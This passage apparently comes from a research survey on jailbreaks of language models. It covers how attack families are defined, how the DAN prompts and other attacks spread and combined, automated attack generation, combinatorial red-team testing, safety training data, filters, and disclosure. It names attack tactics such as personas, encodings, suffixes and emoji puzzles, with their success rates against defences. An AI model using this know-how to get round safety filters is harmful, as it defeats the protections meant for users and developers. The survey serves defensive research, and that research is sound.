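Annotator agreement is the easiest test to run. The annotators should be people who did not design the scheme, and agreement on hybrids should be reported separately, because attacks with one obvious tactic can raise the average and hide disagreement about the rest. Maple and colleagues report an inter-rater reliability of 0.88, but their raters were judging whether responses were unsafe, not which category an attack belonged to. Good agreement on categories would show that people can apply the rules, but people could also agree perfectly on which prompts are longer than 200 words, so it would not show that attacks in the same category have anything else in common.

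Families should also stay much the same when analysts divide the components slightly differently. Suppose an analyst splits role-play into personas and fictional scenes, and A uses a persona while B uses a scene. A and B now share no component, so their similarity falls from 1/3 to zero, while each still has a similarity of 1/3 with C. The role-play family disappears, although the attacks have not changed. To test a real collection, researchers could split and merge components in several reasonable ways, repeat the grouping each time and count how often each pair of attacks stays together. They should also repeat the grouping with some attacks left out, particularly variants of the same method.

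Variants of a single method can have a large effect on a family's average. Fang and colleagues report that the best search method depends on the target. On GPT-4, feedback attacks had an average success rate of 71.5% and sampling attacks 45.0%, while on GPT-5.1, sampling attacks led by 50.9% to 26.8%. They suggest that feedback helps only when the model's refusals are informative enough to guide the search. But two of the five sampling attacks are variants of one method, JAIL-CON, and they succeeded on 90% and 94% of requests to GPT-5.1. If the published figure is a simple average, the other three sampling attacks averaged only 23.5%, slightly less than the feedback attacks, so sampling's lead on GPT-5.1 comes from JAIL-CON.

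A stronger test is whether a family predicts results that nobody used to define it. In Fang and colleagues' data, knowing that an attack uses obfuscation says little about whether it will succeed. Mousetrap and one JAIL-CON variant are both labeled as sampling and obfuscation, but on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time and the JAIL-CON variant never succeeded. On GPT-5.1, success rates for attacks in the obfuscation class ranged from 0% to 94%.

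Formal wrappers look more like a real family. On GPT-5.1, the three attacks had an average success rate of 65.2%. One reached 78%, so the other two must have averaged about 59%. On GPT-OSS-120B, the same three averaged 2.1%, so none can have exceeded about 6%. The attacks use different formats, yet all three did fairly well on one model and failed on the other. Fang and colleagues suggest that developers train commercial assistants to handle code and structured requests reliably, which may leave them more open to attacks in those formats. Three attacks are too few to confirm a family, and the pattern might instead reflect that all three are single-pass. Researchers could test the grouping by checking whether a fourth formal wrapper gives similar results.

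The same test can be run with defences. If a defence that stops some attacks in a family also stops new members more reliably than it stops attacks outside the family, the family is useful for more than classification. Kirch and colleagues' probes provide a partial test. They mostly did poorly on attacks left out of their training, but the study did not separate left-out attacks that had close relatives in the training set from those that had none.

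A better experiment would hold out one attack and train two versions of the same detector, one on the attack's relatives and one on an equal number of unrelated attacks. If the version trained on relatives caught the held-out attack more often at the same false-alarm rate, the family would have some predictive value. A third version, trained on the attacks that share the most components with the held-out one, would show whether the family adds anything to a plain list of components. For attack A, the third version's training set would include both B and C, whereas any division into two families would separate A from at least one of them.

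## Can we trace how attacks developed from one another?

Attacks form a lineage if whoever made each later attack took something from an earlier one. Attacks can belong to the same family without this history. To show a lineage, researchers need evidence of how an attack was made as well as what it contains.

### Four kinds of evidence

The table runs from the weakest kind of evidence to the strongest.

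| Evidence | What the researcher has | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Similar components | Two attacks that use the same tactics or search steps | Two people may have had the same idea |
| Dated textual overlap | Long passages in common, with dates for each copy | The earliest surviving copy may not be the original |
| Declared or coded borrowing | A statement that the makers took a part from an earlier attack, or code that copies or imports it | Makers may leave out some of their sources |
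| Recorded parentage | A log, kept while the attack was under construction, of what its makers started from | The log may omit informal influences |

Two attacks can share a component even if neither borrowed from the other, because some ideas are obvious enough for people to invent independently. A shared component is stronger evidence of borrowing when it is rare. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 1% chance that one attack borrowed from another, and that a borrower would have a 90% chance of sharing a certain component. If half of all attacks use that component anyway, as might be true of role-play, finding it in both attacks raises the probability of borrowing to only 1.8%. If 1% of attacks use it, the probability rises to 48%.

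Two attacks can share a rare component even if neither was derived from the other. Their makers may both have taken it from a third attack, or each may have thought of it after seeing the same new feature in the target model. Similarity also doesn't show which attack came first, so a researcher needs dates to tell which could have been the source.

A lack of similarity does not rule out descent either. *MalTree* (2026), a study that arranges more than 100,000 malware samples in a tree, compares programs by the functions they import and export. MooBot overlaps little with Mirai, the botnet program it derives from, because their makers built them differently, but function names specific to Mirai still reveal the connection. According to the paper, only the code can show whether a program is a modified copy of another, borrows one part of it, or developed in parallel. Paraphrasing an earlier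 jailbreak could hide the new one's origin in the same way.

Dates alone are poor evidence that one attack developed from another. Brodt and colleagues describe a sequence in which attackers first exploited conflicts between system and user instructions, then adopted personas, and later added obfuscation and attacks over several turns. This order does not establish that the later attackers built on the personas. The periods also overlapped, since Wei and colleagues tested both role-play and Base64 obfuscation in spring 2023.

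### How "Do Anything Now" spread

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked jailbreaks across the internet by looking for overlapping text in dated prompts. They collected 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. Their 14 sources were three Reddit forums, six Discord chat servers, three websites and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own tags. Three people then labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

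The researchers compared every pair of jailbreak prompts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5, then used the Louvain algorithm to divide the prompts into groups with many links inside them and few between them. This produced 131 "communities" of prompts. About 91% had fewer than nine prompts, and these small communities typically appeared on two sources and lasted 42 days. The larger ones averaged seven sources and 208 days.

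The community that Shen and colleagues named "Basic" contains the original DAN prompt and its close variants. DAN, short for "do anything now", is a persona that supposedly has no rules. The first example appeared on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023, and variants began to appear on other forums and Discord servers on 9 February. The last was seen on 11 October. The researchers suggest that the prompt stopped spreading because OpenAI and other developers kept patching their models. They call "Basic" the earliest community, although another large community has the same first date in their data.

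This is good evidence of copying, because people working independently would be very unlikely to write the same few hundred words, but it does not show which earlier version each variant came from. The January post may not have been the original, since the collection covered only 14 sources and depended on users to tag their posts.

The evidence is weaker when the text changes more. A community called "Advanced" first appeared on 8 February 2023, a month after "Basic". Its prompts add other tactics, such as claiming that the model is in a developer mode, and average 934 tokens compared with 426 for "Basic". The grouping method cannot confirm that "Advanced" descends from "Basic", though this is plausible. If someone copied a 426-token prompt in full and added 508 tokens, the two prompts would score 1 − 508/934, or 0.46, on a common measure of similarity (1 minus the number of edits divided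 by the longer text's length). That score is too low for a direct link, even though one prompt contains the other.

Jailbreaks usually reached websites last, an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. But prompts in the "Anarchy" community took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because Discord users asked each other not to post them publicly. A researcher without access to those servers would have dated "Anarchy" more than three months late, and might have mistaken an imitation for the original.

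The route also changed during the year. From September 2023, websites contributed more than 75% of the jailbreaks in the collection, and several new communities appeared there. In a later sample, *PrompTrend* (2025) traced 42.9% of first sightings to Discord. The two results need not conflict, because where a jailbreak is first seen depends on which platforms the researchers watch.

Accounts can provide stronger evidence than text that one prompt developed from another. When a single account posts a series of similar prompts, its owner has almost certainly seen the earlier ones, which is much harder to establish when the prompts come from two strangers. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, but 28 worked on them for more than 100 days. One Discord account refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

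### Changes in use during 2023

The date a prompt first appeared doesn't show how long people used it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) estimated use from votes on JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and rated jailbreaks. The votes, which covered 76 prompts, were recovered from 188 archived copies of the site from February to December 2023.

They then simulated ten uses of a jailbreak per day. Each simulated user was equally likely to be a novice, who tended to pick prompts with many net votes, or an experienced user, who tended to pick the prompts gaining votes fastest. In the simulation, different prompts dominated at different times. But the results are estimates of popularity on one website, and nobody observed the prompts in use.

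The record also doesn't reliably show which prompt came first. Piet and colleagues treated each prompt as new on the day its net votes peaked and ignored its earlier votes. A prompt posted in March could therefore enter the record in June, after prompts that imitated it. Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, later changes in the record reflect people's preferences among old prompts rather than new prompts.

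Piet and colleagues also measured change by training a detector on the first month of data. These data included prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection, which Piet's team had relabelled by hand. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks that the detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, so jailbreaks were changing, but slowly. We would expect gradual change if people mostly revised existing prompts, but it could also occur if they wrote new ones in a familiar style. The test covered only handwritten, single-message jailbreaks meant to work with many requests, so other kinds may have changed faster.

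Evidence conflicts on whether jailbreaks became more elaborate. Shen and colleagues found that shared jailbreaks grew longer over time and averaged 1.5 times the length of ordinary prompts. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts in real conversations were no more complex than other conversations, and that users' strategies stayed much the same while the models' replies became less toxic. But longer prompts are not necessarily more complex, and the prompts people share may differ from those they use themselves. The 2025 paper suggests that academic research may be the only source of truly new, highly complex jailbreaks. If so, forum posts would reveal little about how those attacks developed.

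### What the arrows mean in AutoJailbreak

Attacks published in papers should be easier to trace than those posted on forums, because papers have dates and usually name their sources. In *AutoJailbreak*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) examined more than 28 attacks and 12 defences and graphed the "dependency" relations among them. Each node is an optimisation solution, a particular way to improve an attack or defence. Each arrow runs from one solution to another that strengthens or weakens the jailbreak by comparison. The graphs are acyclic, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

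These arrows represent a functional relation, though they can look like a family tree. An arrow from one method to another would be correct if the second worked better, even if its designers had never heard of the first. Lu and colleagues describe their approach as causal analysis, but it concerns what causes attacks to succeed, not how researchers influenced one another.

Their own results show how ranking attacks by performance can differ from tracing which one borrowed from another. TAP did better than PAIR on Mistral, with a success rate of 63.5% to 50.3%, but worse on GPT-3.5, with 14.6% to 18.8%. An arrow based on performance would therefore point in opposite directions for the two models. Whether TAP's designers borrowed from PAIR does not depend on which model someone later tests.

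The paper's account of two new attacks contains historical evidence. The first attack starts from AutoDAN-GA, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters a pool of prompts and keeps the most promising. The new attack adds five ways of altering prompts and a method of preparing the starting pool from GPTFuzzer, a way to widen the initial search from SMJ, and a method of choosing prompts from OpenSesame. Lu and colleagues modified this last method by having a language model do the scoring. The second attack starts from Tastle and adds parts of PAIR, TAP and SBJ. For both attacks, the paper identifies what came from each source.

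A citation without such an explanation is weaker evidence, because researchers also cite attacks they only tested or compared with their own. Shared code can be stronger evidence if it belongs to the attack itself rather than to a common framework like Jailbreak Foundry's.

### What changed in RedDarwin's attacks

RedDarwin provides much more detail because its coding agent kept records while it revised and combined published attacks. For each candidate, the system stored the parents, the proposed change, the reason for it and the test results. It kept 65 of its 72 candidates. Ma and colleagues analysed the version histories of these 65 procedures, which contain 678 changes to code, and identified 168 revisions linked to measured improvements. They assigned each revision to one of six functional modules:

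- Input representation is the form in which the request reaches the target, such as an encoding or another language.
- The decoding procedure is how the target or a helper model recovers the request.
- Interaction semantics covers the role, scenario or task around the request.
- Output requirements specify what the reply should contain and how the model should arrange it.
- Search and control determines how the attack responds to earlier results.
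- Candidate compilation assembles the other parts into the final prompt.

The agent often revised the interaction semantics and output requirements. It changed the input representation less often, but those changes were more likely to survive into later versions. They also tended to come early, making up 21 of the 65 surviving first revisions but only 11 of the 74 surviving later ones. Surviving changes to output requirements tended to come later, with 10 among the first revisions and 24 among the later ones. The agent seems to have decided how to present the request before working on what to require in the reply.

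These figures are approximate. Ma and colleagues report 168 revisions, but their counts of those that survived (142) and those that did not (30) add up to 172, and their counts of first and later revisions add up to 139. The analysis also includes only changes that accompanied an improvement, so it cannot show how often changes to each module failed.

In a separate experiment, the agent revised four attacks over four rounds. One of them, PastTense, originally worked by setting a request in the past. The later versions kept this idea but added a historical reconstruction over several turns and a fallback for refusals. Later versions were not always better, and CodeChameleon's performance peaked before the last round.

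### Reuse without a parent

At a finer level, Ma and colleagues divided the 65 procedures into 364 distinct mechanisms, only 24 of which occurred in more than one procedure. Some of those 24, however, were shared by many procedures. The most common, in which the target restores hidden text piece by piece, occurred in 35. These counts depend on how finely the researchers divided the attacks.

Attacks that used common mechanisms were not consistently stronger. Two mechanisms each appeared in 22 or 23 attack procedures, and those procedures had average success rates of 67.4% and 82.4% in development. Two other mechanisms each appeared in only four procedures, which averaged 95.2% for one mechanism and 52.8% for the other. These rates are for whole procedures, so they do not measure what each mechanism contributed. Ma and colleagues conclude that a mechanism's value depends on the rest of the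 attack.

The most common mechanisms may still be somewhat associated with success. All 72 candidates averaged about 60% in development, as calculated from their published scores. For each of the eight most reused mechanisms, the procedures that used it averaged between 67% and 83%. One possible reason is that the agent's combinations and inventions scored highly and could reuse earlier mechanisms that had worked.

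The reuse counts also suggest that the recorded parents may omit some borrowing. RedDarwin produced only 25 combinations and inventions, so at least 10 of the 35 procedures with the most common mechanism must be revisions of single attacks. Each of these revisions has a different published attack as its only recorded parent. Unless all of those published attacks already used the mechanism, the agent either carried it over from its work on other attacks or invented it more than once. It could well have carried it over, because it could consult a shared history of earlier trials.

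### Why the record forms a network

RedDarwin's combinations each have two parents, so they do not fit a family tree of the kind used for species, in which each branch grows from a single earlier branch. For example, EmojiCtxInject, which later became a parent itself, combined an attack that turns the request into an emoji puzzle with VirtualContext, which uses an invented earlier reply from the model.

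| Parents | Offspring | Average success in development |
|---|---|---|
| EmojiJailbreak and VirtualContext | EmojiCtxInject | 36.5% |
| AdversarialTales and EmojiCtxInject | RebusProppExeg | 82.5% |
| EmojiCtxInject and h4rm3l | RebusTranscr | 100% |

RebusTranscr has two parents, EmojiCtxInject and h4rm3l, and EmojiCtxInject also has two. Showing all of these links requires a network, because a tree allows each attack only one parent. The network is still acyclic, because no attack can be its own ancestor.

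EmojiCtxInject scored 24 points below its stronger parent, and RedDarwin did not keep it as an attack, but both of its offspring use its puzzle. If Ma and colleagues had published only the successful attacks, a reader might have concluded that the puzzle in RebusTranscr came directly from EmojiJailbreak. Human researchers also abandon attacks that don't work, and may never mention them in their papers.

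An attack may not keep every component of the attacks it was developed from. VirtualContext is one of RebusTranscr's ancestors, yet the published description of RebusTranscr includes the puzzle but not VirtualContext's invented reply. Someone comparing the two finished attacks might find little sign of the connection.

RedDarwin's network records the history of an automated process, not of human research. By design, the system assigned one parent to each revision and two to each combination. h4rm3l is a parent of 7 of the 15 combinations, but that count reflects the system's preference for parents with successful offspring and doesn't measure how much h4rm3l influenced other researchers. People can borrow from any number of sources and may forget where an idea came from.

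### Reconstructing the published literature

A study of human research would need every available version of each paper, the change history of its code, and forum posts with their dates and replies. RedDarwin's 47 starting attacks, which Ma and colleagues list by the date each paper first appeared online (August 2023 to May 2026), would make a manageable first sample. Those running the study should also ask the papers' authors for abandoned versions, which could supply missing intermediate attacks like EmojiCtxInject.

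Researchers tracing how jailbreaks developed would first have to combine duplicates. *Malware Lineage in the Wild* (2017) treats samples with the same set of functions as one version, which reduced 131 samples of the PICSYS malware family to three versions. Without a similar step, reposts of one jailbreak could be mistaken for a series of new attacks, each derived from the last. Matching attacks by name can miss duplicates, since RedDarwin's combination of two attacks, LRL and PAP, appears under two different names in the same paper.

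The result would be a graph in which an arrow means "derived from". *Malware Lineage in the Wild* lets a version have several parents, as happens when two lines of development merge. *Artificial Intelligence Based Malware Analysis* (2017) also allows several starting points, so the attacks need not share a single ancestor. The people coding the literature could follow these rules:

- Draw an arrow only if the makers of the later attack took an identifiable part from the earlier one, and record which part.
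- Label each arrow with the strongest of the four kinds of evidence for it, and keep arrows based only on similar components separate from the rest.
- Do not count a citation made for comparison, or an improvement in performance, as descent.
- Check that the makers of the later attack could have seen the earlier one, including through a private server or an unpublished draft.
- Allow any number of parents, and record "unknown" where the evidence runs out.

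Two people should code each attack separately and report how often they agree on which earlier attacks it developed from. They should judge each paper's statements about borrowing before they see any comparison of components, because a strong resemblance might lead them to read an ambiguous citation as an admission of borrowing.

The researchers could test their method on RedDarwin by hiding its records of parentage. The 15 combinations have 30 parental links in total. If the method proposed 40 links and 24 were correct, it would have found 80% of the real links, but only 60% of its proposed links would be right. The researchers should compare these figures with the results of matching attacks by similarity alone. They could then remove EmojiCtxInject and see whether the method leaves a gap or draws a false link in its place. Lu and colleagues' two attacks, with eight declared sources between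 them, would allow a small test on combinations that people designed.

RedDarwin cannot show how often the method mistakes independent invention for borrowing, because its attacks came from a process with a shared history. To measure that error rate, the researchers could give several teams the same starting attacks and have each develop new ones without seeing the others' work. Any arrow the method drew between two teams' new attacks would be an error. If it drew such arrows for 20% of the pairs, an arrow between two published attacks would need stronger evidence than resemblance.

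## How can defenders use knowledge of shared components?

Defenders can make use of a shared component without knowing whether one jailbreak's author copied it from another. If two jailbreaks contain the same cipher, for example, a filter that decodes it helps against both. Developers can also use components to decide which attacks to test and which examples to include in safety training.

### Testing combinations

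The easiest way to test a model is to try jailbreaks already in circulation. A provider can pass this test by blocking their exact wording, so FAR.AI rebuilt public techniques in new words. Known prompts are also a poor sample, because people mostly share what worked on earlier models. Testers can estimate how often new attacks would work by trying random combinations of components, which include attacks that nobody has posted.

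*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) measured how many different attacks this approach finds. Its system had a language model rewrite each harmful request using one fixed tactic and several random ones. On 159 requests to GPT-4, it succeeded 79.9% of the time, about the same as PAIR's 78.6%. Each method then got 30 tries per request, and the study recorded how often it found one, two, three, four and five clearly different successful prompts. The average of those five rates was 60.1% for WildTeaming and 44.9% for PAIR. AutoDAN, tested on Vicuna, had a standard success rate of 89.3% but averaged 19.4% on this measure because it almost never found a second distinct successful prompt. The study compared prompts by their text embeddings, so two different prompts might still exploit the same weakness.

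The number of possible attacks grows quickly with the number of components. Ten optional components give 10 single-component attacks, 45 pairs and 1,024 subsets, counting the empty one. Five attacks with two components each could cover all ten components but only 5 of the 45 pairs. If two components work only together and the tester has put them in separate attacks, the test will miss the danger.

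Software testers face the same problem. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines *t*-way coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of values for *t* factors that appear in a test set. A covering array is a small set of tests with full coverage for a chosen *t*.

For ten on-or-off components and *t* = 2, six tests are enough. One test leaves out every component. Each component appears in three of the other five tests, and since there are ten ways to choose three tests from five, each component gets a different set. Any two of these sets share at least one test, and each has a test the other lacks. So for every pair of components, at least one test includes both, one includes neither, one includes only the first, and one includes only the second.

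Even so, 30 of the 120 possible trios never appear together in these six tests. Each test that uses components contains six of them, so defenders cannot tell from a success which ones mattered. Defenders who collect only one response per test would also usually miss a pair that works only 20% of the time. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, notes that methods based on covering arrays aim for variety and coverage and do not predict how interactions affect a model's behaviour.

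Coverage also depends on how the tester defines the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. If "encoding" is a single on-or-off factor, a test with Base64 covers it, and the tester may never try ROT13. The paper also cites evidence that activating more of a network's neurons does not always find more faults, so it judges a set of tests by the failures they expose.

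FAR.AI's random pool draws on 23 core strategies, 18 choices of transformation and 7 choices of follow-up. These form 2,898 combinations if all are valid, so 1,000 variants can include at most about a third of them. A developer with a similar budget could start with a covering array, repeat each test several times, and then remove components one at a time from the attacks that succeed.

### Training on mined tactics

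WildTeaming's main purpose was to produce training data. The researchers took about 16,850 harmful prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations. They examined about 200 by hand and defined 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 look for these and any new ones in the rest. GPT-4 found about 105,000 instances, which the researchers grouped into roughly 5,700 clusters based on how similar their definitions were, though a stricter similarity threshold would have produced more. The average prompt had more than six tactics, so by this count most of these users were already writing hybrids.

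The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompts with model answers. Some are direct harmful requests, and others combine such a request with two to seven random tactics. The dataset also includes harmless versions of both: direct questions that sound dangerous, and prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. These are meant to prevent over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* notes that superficial cues such as safety-related keywords often trigger over-refusal, and that jailbreak detectors can have the same problem.

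The researchers trained versions of Llama 2 7B on general instructions plus different parts of the dataset. The first row of the table shows a comparison model trained on an existing instruction set that includes its own refusals.

| Safety data | Success of DAN prompts | Success of new WildJailbreak attacks | Refusal of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing instruction set | 49.7% | 60.4% | 1.6% |
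| Direct prompts only, harmful and harmless | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Harmful prompts only, direct and combined | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The model trained on all four kinds of data resisted many more attacks without refusing more harmless prompts, and its general abilities changed little. The model trained only on harmful examples seems to have learned to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak. It also did worse than the first model on the DAN prompts, so the harmless examples may have improved resistance to attacks as well as reduced over-refusal.

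Attack success fell by 97% on new attacks made the same way as the training data, but by 72% on the DAN prompts, which came from another source. Even the DAN prompts were somewhat familiar, since people were sharing them when users wrote the mined conversations.

### Does the training carry over to unseen attacks?

A test on new requests may not include new attacks. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), for example, trains on PAIR versions of 100 harmful requests and tests on 100 other requests in the same format. This test can show that the model has not merely memorised the training requests, but not whether it resists other kinds of jailbreak.

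*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested a Llama 3.1 8B model on five attacks left out of its training. The training examples came from an attacking model that was given no jailbreak templates and had to discover ways to rewrite requests. The attacker's reward was the product of two scores, one for how specific and convincing the answer was and one for how well it fulfilled the original request, so the attacker could not do well by making the request harmless.

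StrongREJECT scores run from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully specific and convincing answer. The average score across the five attacks fell by 43.2%. An otherwise identical model trained on one fixed family of attacks did not generalise this way, which suggests that varied training examples matter.

The largest improvements were against AutoDAN, TAP and the persuasion attack PAP. Markasserithodi and colleagues suggest that the attacking model had rediscovered framings that all three use, such as fiction and personas. If so, the defender's training had already covered many components of these new attacks. Translation into rare languages was less like the training examples, and its score on one benchmark rose from 0.040 to 0.115. Ready-made GCG attacks were an exception to this pattern, as they never succeeded against the trained model.

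PAIR, which adapts to refusals, remained more effective, and its score fell by only 20% to 28%. Handwritten role-play templates still succeeded 27.8% of the time. The model refused none of 100 ordinary harmless prompts, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Its extra refusals were mostly for fiction and role-play. Some of its resistance to attacks may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse fiction, which would also affect novelists.

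Other defences generalise without a catalogue of attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. It rejected 96.44% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.58% when its training also included human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. Its over-refusal rate was about 10% in both cases. *Steering Beyond the Support* (ICML 2026) simulates the internal states that jailbreaks produce and trains a mechanism to push them back towards refusal. It uses no examples of jailbreak strategies, yet most attack success rates were below 5% across six families of attack and three models.

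Training on direct requests alone did little in WildTeaming's experiment, which used a base model with no earlier safety training. AttentionSwitch and the steering method may work by strengthening refusal mechanisms that safety training has already created. That would fit the results for ReFAT, which improved resistance to several attacks by training the model to refuse without its usual refusal signal.

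Training on two kinds of attack does not always help more than training on one. *MixAT* (2025) trains on persuasive rewrites combined with small changes to the model's representation of the input. On Zephyr 7B, this reduced the success rate of BEAST, an attack not used in the training, from 87.5% to zero. But training only on changes to the representation also reduced it to zero.

### What gives a hybrid away?

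Even an attack that gets past a model's training may leave traces that a filter can catch. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, tested 17 jailbreak methods on nine models, then added eight external defences. They sorted the methods into six categories:

- Human-based attacks use prompts that people shared online.
- Obfuscation-based attacks disguise the request.
- Heuristic-based attacks alter starting prompts through random or genetic search.
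- Feedback-based attacks revise a prompt using gradients or scores.
- Fine-tuning-based attacks train a language model to write the prompts.
- Generation-parameter-based attacks leave the request alone and change the settings that control how the model produces text.

The table gives average success rates for selected attacks. Prompt-Guard is a small classifier from Meta that looks for malicious prompts.

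| Attack | No added defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt-Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | 87% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 9% | 12% | 2% |
| Zulu translation | 30% | 4% | 29% | 4% |
| Base64 combination | 28% | 28% | 28% | 6% |
| PAIR | 64% | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 63% | 57% | 36% |

LAA was the strongest attack without added defences, but Prompt-Guard alone stopped it completely. The team's earlier preprint, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), describes LAA as a template followed by a suffix found through random search, which makes it a hybrid. Prompt-Guard also stopped the three handwritten prompts, so it probably detected LAA by its template. The perplexity filter had no effect, perhaps because the long, readable template kept the prompt's average perplexity low despite the suffix.

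Each component an attacker adds can give defenders another chance to detect the attack. Suppose one filter catches a persona 60% of the time and another catches a suffix 50% of the time. If the filters err independently, an attack with both parts gets through only 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5). But one component can hide another. If encoding the persona reduces its detection rate to 10%, the attack gets through 45% of the time (0.9 × 0.5).

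The Base64 combination has several unusual parts (the encoding, a required opening and style rules), yet neither Prompt-Guard nor the perplexity filter reduced its success. Defenders need filters that detect the particular traces an attack leaves, and adding more filters of the same kind may achieve little.

PAIR, TAP and DrAttack remained more effective under all eight defences. Chu and colleagues attribute this to their more natural and varied prompts, which do not start from fixed templates. Xu and colleagues also observe that attacks that reuse fixed patterns are easier to detect. A filter that detects a familiar persona by its wording may miss the same persona when PAIR rewords it. Recognising the underlying tactic is harder, though GPT-5 identified more jailbreaks when researchers gave it a taxonomy.

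The remaining success rates should be compared with those for plain requests under the same defences. Without any added defence, the models answered 42% of plain requests, many of them about subjects such as political campaigning, so some of PAIR's remaining 16% may be answers that the models would have given anyway. Chu and colleagues' two measures for the defences, bypass rate and success rate, also don't count the harmless requests that the defences block. If eight filters each blocked 2% of harmless requests independently, together they would block about 15%.

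How well a filter works can also depend on the model it protects. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), paraphrasing prompts before the model read them reduced attack success from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Mistral 7B, the rate was 50% without paraphrasing and 60% with it, although the paper calls that result provisional because it came from a rule-based judge.

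### Keeping a detector current

Attackers can replace a template once a filter recognises it, so detectors need updating. Piet and colleagues found that a fixed detector missed more jailbreaks as the months passed. They also tried retraining it every week on its own labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, without any new human labels. The method relies on attacks changing gradually, because a detector that does not recognise a completely new attack will label it harmless and then train on that mistake.

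To detect new attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second system that separates the reusable part of a prompt from the harmful request. It attaches the reusable part to other known harmful requests, sends them to a language model and checks whether the model answers. The system needs no labelled examples. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks while the retrained detector missed 0.2%, but it found some GCG and AutoDAN attacks that the retrained detector missed. They suggest using it to alert human analysts.

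### FAR.AI's five recommendations

Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, so that one can catch what another misses. Their five recommendations draw on publicly described defences and their own experience of attacking models.

Measured results, including those from JailbreakRadar, most clearly support independent input and output filters. Timm and colleagues say that filters should handle common encodings, structured data and text inside images, and check the whole conversation.

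One recommendation is to test combined jailbreaks across several turns, languages and media, and to turn each successful attack into a reusable template for later tests. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in two of four models, which supports such testing as a way to find weaknesses but doesn't show that it leads to safer models. WildTeaming's training results are closer to evidence of a safety benefit, although they come from a small model.

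Evidence for monitoring internal signals is mixed. The recommended approach is to train classifiers on a model's activations to detect an unsafe answer before the model finishes it. Timm and colleagues argue that these classifiers can be harder to evade than text filters because they depend on the model's own computation. However, many of Kirch and colleagues' probes did worse than guessing on unfamiliar attacks. AttentionSwitch and the steering method change internal states rather than monitor them, and show that this can block attacks.

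Timm and colleagues give reasons and cite earlier work for the other two recommendations, but report no effect sizes. One recommendation is to monitor the model's hidden reasoning, which may reveal a harmful plan in plain language even when the final answer is in code. Users do not see this reasoning, so developers do not need to train it to follow users' instructions about style.

Defenders can also strengthen the instruction hierarchy, which means training a model to put developers' instructions above users'. This could weaken components that assign a new role or forbid refusals. In JailbreakRadar, a related but much simpler defence, reminding the model to behave safely, reduced average success rates by only 3 to 9 percentage points. The hierarchy could backfire when attackers can edit the system prompt, unless the model's safety rules rank above that prompt.

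Timm and colleagues suggest that the strongest safeguards they tested came from more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is plausible, but comparing companies cannot separate the effect of the layers from differences in training.

### Does publishing components help attackers?

Researchers who catalogue components also make them easier to combine. RedDarwin's agent succeeded on twice as many requests when it had the 47 published attacks as when it had none. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, used GPT-4o to extract ideas from jailbreak papers, then used those ideas to prepare an attacking model. After its first round of training, the attacker succeeded 73% of the time against one defended model. The researchers built it to train a better defender, but someone could copy only the attacker. A ranking of components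 by marginal lift would save an attacker even more work by showing which ones to try first.

The case for publishing is that defenders need common tests and training data. *WildTeaming at Scale* argues that a shortage of public resources holds back safety research, and it was released with its code and dataset, WildJailbreak. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses the dataset's harmless prompts to measure over-refusal, which helps defenders more than attackers. If every developer used a private test, outsiders could not tell whether one model was safer than another or had merely faced easier attacks.

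Piet and colleagues defend releasing their dataset by saying that its jailbreaks were already public. Chu and colleagues say the benefits of their study outweigh a relatively small increase in risk, and they promise to share their findings with the affected providers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Neither team measured the benefit or the risk. Prior publication is also a weaker defense for hybrids, because a combination can be new and dangerous even if all its parts are well known.

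FAR.AI publishes its categories, methods and overall results but withholds operational details of the successful jailbreaks. Its chart of marginal lifts labels at least some primitives only by number. It sent an unredacted report to frontier companies before publication, and offers it on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers. Outsiders can examine the test's design and counts, but they cannot reproduce the attacks without FAR.AI's approval.

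Private disclosure works best for models that a company hosts, since the company can add a filter without retraining the model. It helps less with open-weight models, because anyone who has already downloaded one can keep running it without the fix.
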